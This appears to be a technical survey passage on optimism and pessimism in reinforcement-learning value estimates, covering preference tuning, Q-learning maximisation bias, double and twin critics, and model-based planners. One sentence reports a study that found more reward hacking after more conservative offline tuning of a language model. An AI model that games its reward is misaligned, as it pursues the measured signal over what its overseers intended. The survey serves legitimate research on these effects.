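Here J*(r) is the highest value any policy could achieve if r were the true reward, and w sets the strength of the term. The sign is +1 when people keep comparing new answers and −1 when the data are fixed.

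Suppose the comparisons establish that one answer is worth 2 but are consistent with any value from 0 to 5 for a second answer. With a sign of +1, VPO sets the second answer's value to 5. The language model then produces that answer, people compare it with others, and the next round corrects the value if it is wrong. With a sign of −1, VPO sets the second answer's value to 2 or less, so the language model has no reason to prefer it.

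Comparisons identify only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward would raise J* without changing the fit. To prevent this, Cen and colleagues require the rewards to average zero over a chosen set of reference answers. With this constraint, the extra term pushes the language model towards the reference answers when tuning on fixed data and away from them when tuning on live data. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats the choice of reference answers as part of the design.

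Cen and colleagues prove that regret shrinks at the usual rates in both settings when rewards are linear. They also report that their method outperforms existing ones at summarising text and answering science questions.

Conservative offline tuning may not protect a model that later learns online. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report more reward hacking after more conservative offline tuning, but the evidence is weak. They tested only three levels of conservatism, and they interpret the sign of their main measure in a way that contradicts their definition of it.

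## Should a value function be biased up or down while the agent is still learning?

A value function should not be biased in either direction if its estimates are accurate. While they are still noisy, a downward bias tends to help when mistakes do serious damage, and an upward bias helps when the agent would otherwise overlook good options. But an agent rarely starts with unbiased estimates, because common learning methods overestimate values even when the designer adds no bonus.

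### Why Q-learning overestimates

Q-learning moves each estimate towards a target of

r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

When the estimates are noisy, the largest one usually has a positive error. This is the optimizer's curse again, usually called maximisation bias in Q-learning.

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, calculate its size for a simple case. There are M actions with the same true value, and the error in each estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere between −τ and τ. On average, the target is then too high by

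γτ(M − 1)/(M + 1)

The M errors divide the range from −τ to τ into M + 1 parts, each with an average length of 2τ/(M + 1). The largest error is therefore τ − 2τ/(M + 1) = τ(M − 1)/(M + 1) on average, and discounting multiplies this by γ. With eight actions, the bias is 7γτ/9, or about 0.78γτ.

This bias builds up from state to state. With γ = 0.99, τ = 1 and eight equally good actions in every state, each step adds 0.77. If errors of this size never shrank, the overestimate would reach 0.77/(1 − 0.99) = 77.

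The bias is smaller when one action is clearly better than the others. It disappears when the best action's value exceeds all others by more than 2τ, because that action then always has the highest estimate. Changing how the agent explores doesn't remove the bias in general. For a small task with normally distributed rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) proves a minimum overestimate that applies to every exploration rule that explores enough. This minimum grows with the variance of the rewards and the number of actions.

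### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of value estimates and trains them on different experience. It uses one set to choose the highest-valued action in the next state and takes that action's value from the other. If an action ranks first only because the first set happens to overestimate it, the second set is unlikely to contain the same error.

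Using one set of estimates to choose an action and a second set to value it can replace an overestimate with an underestimate. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the first set picks the better one 80% of the time. The second set then gives the chosen action an average value of 0.8, although the best action is worth 1.

Double DQN, a popular version of double Q-learning for neural networks, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the second. The copy shares many of the network's errors, so some overestimation remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of values on different batches of experience and used each set to evaluate the actions chosen with the other. Their agent overestimated less than Double DQN and did better on 47 of 57 Atari games, although the two sets shared every layer of the network except the last.

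### Taking the lowest of several estimates

Maxmin Q-learning, the method that Lan and colleagues propose, lets the designer adjust the bias. The agent keeps N estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest. It then takes the largest of these lowest values as the value of the next state. In the simple case above, the average bias becomes

γτ(1 − 2t), where t = 1/(1 + 1/N) × 2/(2 + 1/N) × … × M/(M + 1/N)

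With eight actions this gives:

| Estimates per action (N) | Average bias, as a multiple of γτ |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | +0.78 |
| 2 | +0.40 |
| 3 | +0.13 |
| 4 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.44 |
| No limit | −1 |

With very many estimates of each action's value, every action has at least one estimate that is too low by almost τ. The highest of the actions' lowest estimates is therefore also too low by almost τ.

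Four estimates nearly remove the bias here, but they have to share the data, so each is noisier than a single estimate that uses all of it. By the paper's formula, the lowest of the four has 28% more variance than that single estimate. The variance falls below the single estimate's only with eight or more estimates, which in this case give a clear negative bias. The paper states that some number of estimates both removes the bias and lowers the variance, but by its formulas this takes about 160 actions.

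### One noisy region, slightly good or slightly bad

Lan and colleagues tested the effect of bias in a task with two states. In the first, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0, but leads to a second state with eight actions. Each of these ends the episode with a reward of μ plus random noise between −1 and 1, so going left is better only if μ is positive.

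The paper gives the values of μ as +1 and −1 in the text, but as +0.1 and −0.1 in the caption of the results. The smaller values are almost certainly correct. With μ = +1, no reward in the noisy state would be below 0, so almost any agent would learn that going left is better. Sutton and Barto's version of the task, which Lan and colleagues adapted, also uses −0.1.

Averaged over 5,000 runs, the results were:

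| Method | Noisy state slightly good | Noisy state slightly bad |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned the best policy fastest | Learned the best policy, but more slowly than the others |
| Maxmin, 2 to 8 estimates | Moved towards the best policy | Learned it faster with more estimates |
| Double Q-learning | Settled on a worse policy | Learned the best policy fastest |

An agent that overestimates the noisy state goes there and corrects its estimate from the rewards it receives, while one that underestimates the state tends to stay away. The agents in this test moved at random 10% of the time, so one that preferred going right still went left, toward the noisy state, in 5% of episodes, but that gave it little data for correcting its estimate. Overestimation therefore only delayed learning, while underestimation could prevent it, as with the optimist and the pessimist in the running example.

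Double Q-learning's failure may not be entirely due to the method. The eight actions are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one the agent picks, and two independent, unbiased sets of estimates would give the right value on average. But the values started near zero and moved only 1% of the way towards each new target, so they probably stayed below 0.1 for a long time whatever the method.

Overestimation was less useful when every reward was noisy. Lan and colleagues added noise to the reward of −1 per step in Mountain Car, where a car has to get up a hill in as few steps as possible. With little noise, all the methods did about equally well. With more, Maxmin was the most stable, and at the highest noise level ordinary Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps.

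### The lower of two critics

A robot can combine its motor forces in infinitely many ways, so an agent controlling it can't compare them all. Actor-critic methods instead use a critic network, which estimates the value of an action, and an actor network, which learns to produce actions that the critic rates highly. The actor drifts towards actions that the critic overrates, which has much the same effect as taking a maximum over noisy estimates.

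TD3, an algorithm from 2018, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values in its targets. Many later algorithms do the same, including SAC, a standard method for robot control. Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, write the lower value as

average of the two − spread

where the spread is half the difference between them. If the critics give 10 and 14, the average is 12, the spread is 2, and the lower value is 10. Multiplying the spread by a number β makes the pessimism adjustable. TD3 has β = 1, a neutral agent has β = 0, and a negative β makes the agent optimistic.

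The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument for a downward bias, which is that an underestimate may slow the actor's improvement, but an overestimate pushes the actor towards actions that only look good. This is fair as long as the agent still tries the actions it underrates. In the noisy-state task, the agent rarely tried them, and the underestimate lasted.

Taking the lower of the two critics' values also doesn't correct an overestimate that appears in both. The critics learn from the same experience and the same targets, so they can easily have the same error.

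A penalty changes the agent's choice only if it changes the ranking of actions. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) try to show this in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, using an example in which a familiar action is worth 1 and an untried one is worth 2. The agent estimates these values as 1.01 and 2.1, and the penalties are 0.01 and 0.5. The paper states that the penalties put the familiar action first, but the adjusted values are 1.0 and 1.6, so the agent still correctly chooses the untried action. The penalty on that action would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the order. The paper's method draws the size of the penalty at random, so uncertain actions still have some chance of looking attractive.

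### Adjusting the bias during training

*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) compared an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same agent on two simulated robots. The optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and the pessimistic version did better on Hopper, a robot with one leg. One difference between the tasks is that Hopper's episode ends when it falls, while HalfCheetah's continues. An action whose value is overestimated can therefore make Hopper fall and lose all its remaining reward.

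Moskovitz and colleagues' method, TOP, treats the choice of how optimistic to be as a bandit problem. Before each episode, it picks a degree of optimism from a short list and uses it to train both the critics and the actor. It then measures how much the return improved over the previous episode, and becomes more likely to pick degrees that come with improvements. This doesn't require knowing how large the agent's bias is, and the degree of optimism can change as the agent's estimates improve. Moskovitz and colleagues report that TOP outperformed methods with a fixed degree of optimism.

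Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, used a single adjustable weight to move between overestimation and underestimation. They too found that each bias helps in some environments.

### Better networks instead of lower estimates

Pessimism may be unnecessary if the critic makes smaller errors. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 agent designs on 14 simulated tasks, combining pessimistic critics with general methods for stabilising neural networks. One such method, layer normalisation, rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range. It reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose did. When a network had such stabilisers, adding a pessimistic critic usually made the agent perform worse.

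There were exceptions. TOP did well on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Layer normalisation did very badly on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, where a different kind of normalisation worked better.

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, built an agent called BRO on these findings. It has a critic about seven times the usual size, with layer normalisation, a penalty on large weights and periodic restarts of the networks. It averages its two critics' estimates instead of taking the lower one. On 40 difficult tasks, BRO outperformed the leading methods of the time. Going back to the lower estimate was one of the three most damaging changes the researchers tried, along with shrinking the critic and training less often.

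They also compared three critic designs on simulated dogs, which are among the hardest robots to control. All three agents used the average of two critics:

| Critic network | Average value estimate | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's design | 58 | 764 |
| Earlier large design with spectral normalisation | 154 | 74 |
| Plain network | 120,000 | 167 |

The plain network's estimates far exceeded 1,000, the most an episode in these tasks can return. BRO's design brought the estimates down to a plausible level without any pessimism. But the second network got less reward than the plain one even though its estimates were far lower, so overestimation wasn't the only problem.

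The word "optimistic" in the paper's title describes how BRO explores. A separate policy collects experience by following an upper estimate of the values, which improved performance by around 10%. BRO's learning targets are plain averages, so its success is evidence against biasing the targets downward, but not evidence for biasing them upward.

### Two policies, or a different penalty

An agent can also use different biases for different purposes. Nauman and Cygan's agent, DAC, has an optimistic actor that chooses which actions to try and a pessimistic actor that sets the targets for the critics, so it can explore optimistically without building that optimism into the values it learns. If the two actors behaved too differently, the critics would have little training data on the actions the pessimistic actor chooses, so DAC adjusts the optimism to keep the difference between the actors at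 a set level. It did better than both pessimistic and optimistic agents across 30 tasks.

*DROP* (Kobayashi, 2024) keeps a range of value estimates, from pessimistic to optimistic. The policy learns from the middle of the range.

A penalty on disagreement between critics is pessimism in the terms used here, because it shrinks as the critics learn and come to agree, though Nauman and Cygan interpret it as risk aversion.

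Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, returns to a penalty but bases it on noise in the learning targets, which comes from random rewards, random transitions and the changing policy. Özalp does not penalise disagreement between critics because it is highest for unfamiliar actions, which are the ones an agent should explore. A single critic predicts both the average target and its spread, and the agent subtracts a multiple of the spread. Özalp reports that this is enough to control overestimation, with less computation than two critics need.

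The drawback is that some of this noise never goes away. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 and a coin flip for 10 or nothing, the flip is worth 5 on average and has a standard deviation of 5. An agent that subtracts half the standard deviation values the flip at 2.5, so it takes the sure 4 however many flips it has seen. Özalp acknowledges that the method makes agents risk-averse in random environments.

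### Planners that exploit their own models

Planning with a learned model can make maximisation bias much worse, because the planner compares so many options. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for simulated robots that scores 512 action sequences in each round of its search. If all 512 were equally good and their errors were independent and spread evenly between −τ and τ, the best-looking one would be overrated by 511/513 of τ on average, almost the largest possible error. In practice, similar sequences have similar errors, so the effect is smaller.

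*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model", because a search for high predicted returns also finds the model's optimistic errors. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) also links this problem to the optimizer's curse, and cites a test from machine translation for telling bad scores from bad search. In this test, the model scores a known good answer. If that answer scores lower than the one the search found, the scores are wrong. If it scores higher, the search missed it.

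A predicted return can be too high without changing which plan ranks first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a value inversion, in which the model's ranking reverses the true one. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured how much more return planners predicted than they received. The excess was 2.05 to 2.19 with ten-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans. The researchers expected an overestimate because they had deliberately fitted the value function to err on the high side. They had also suspected that following gradients might exploit the model's errors more than random sampling does. The planner that used only gradients had the largest excess with plans of 20 and 30 steps, though the differences were small. They found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with sampling exploited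 the model more than sampling alone.

One way to limit the damage is to keep the model's predictions out of the training data. *Q-Learning With World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a model only to search for good actions when the agent is choosing what to do. The agent learns its values and policy entirely from real experience. If the search picks an overrated action, the agent carries it out and learns from the result.

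EfficientTDMPC does learn from its own plans. It goes back to states it has stored, makes new plans from them, and trains a policy network to imitate these plans. The agent never carries them out, so experience doesn't directly correct their errors, much as with fixed data. Evers and colleagues therefore add pessimism at this point only. Four models and two value functions give eight estimates of each plan's return, and the planner maximises

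average − β × estimated error of the average

With the default β of 10, the penalty is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the eight estimates.

Much of the method's improvement came from averaging, which doesn't bias the estimate downward. Adding more models to an earlier planner and averaging their predictions improved a measure of learning speed by 10% with two models, 22% with four and 33% with eight. Averaging reduces the errors that the planner can exploit.

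### A fault in the estimates or a feature of the task?

The results from averaging and from BRO suggest that pessimism makes up for a bad estimator, and that a better estimator doesn't need it. But pessimism can help the same agent on one task and not on another. Evers and colleagues compared training with a pessimism penalty (β = 10) and without one (β = 0) on eight tasks. The penalty helped on tasks that can end early, for example when a humanoid robot falls over, but not on the others.

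Most of the tasks that didn't benefit came from the DeepMind Control Suite, so the difference might come from the robots rather than from how episodes end. The best evidence against this is a crawling task that uses the same humanoid as the tasks that benefited, but whose episodes don't end early. The penalty didn't help there. That is only one task, and Evers and colleagues say they haven't tested the rule on other benchmarks.

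The amount of pessimism mattered too. On a humanoid walking task, β = 10 worked best, and β = 30 was still better than no pessimism. Evers (2026), in a thesis with the same title, reports that large values of β hurt performance on a dog-running task and had mixed effects on a reaching task.

Evers and colleagues cite similar findings from *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where pessimism was critical for the humanoid tasks but could hurt on the DeepMind Control Suite. In that study, an agent that had to walk between poles scored 152 with two value functions, 625 with five and 938 with twenty. These scores alone don't show whether the extra value functions helped by making the agent more pessimistic or its estimates less noisy.

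The case against pessimism rests partly on tasks where pessimism would be least useful. Half of the 14 tasks in the comparison of 64 designs came from the DeepMind Control Suite, as did the dog tasks in BRO, and episodes in that suite don't end early. These results therefore don't show that a large, stable critic could do without pessimism on a robot whose episode ends when it falls.

Ending episodes early may also make value estimates less accurate. Suppose a robot can lean forward by up to 10 degrees and keep all its future reward, worth 100, but falls and gets nothing if it leans further. A network tends to smooth over such a sharp drop, so it might predict 30 at 11 degrees, where the true value is 0. If leaning further also makes the robot faster, training can push the actor toward that angle. In a task that continues after a fall, the true value drops less, so the same smoothing causes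 a smaller error. Pessimism could then suit tasks that end early because their values are harder to estimate. To test this, researchers would have to measure the critics' errors near such drops in both kinds of task, as well as the returns.
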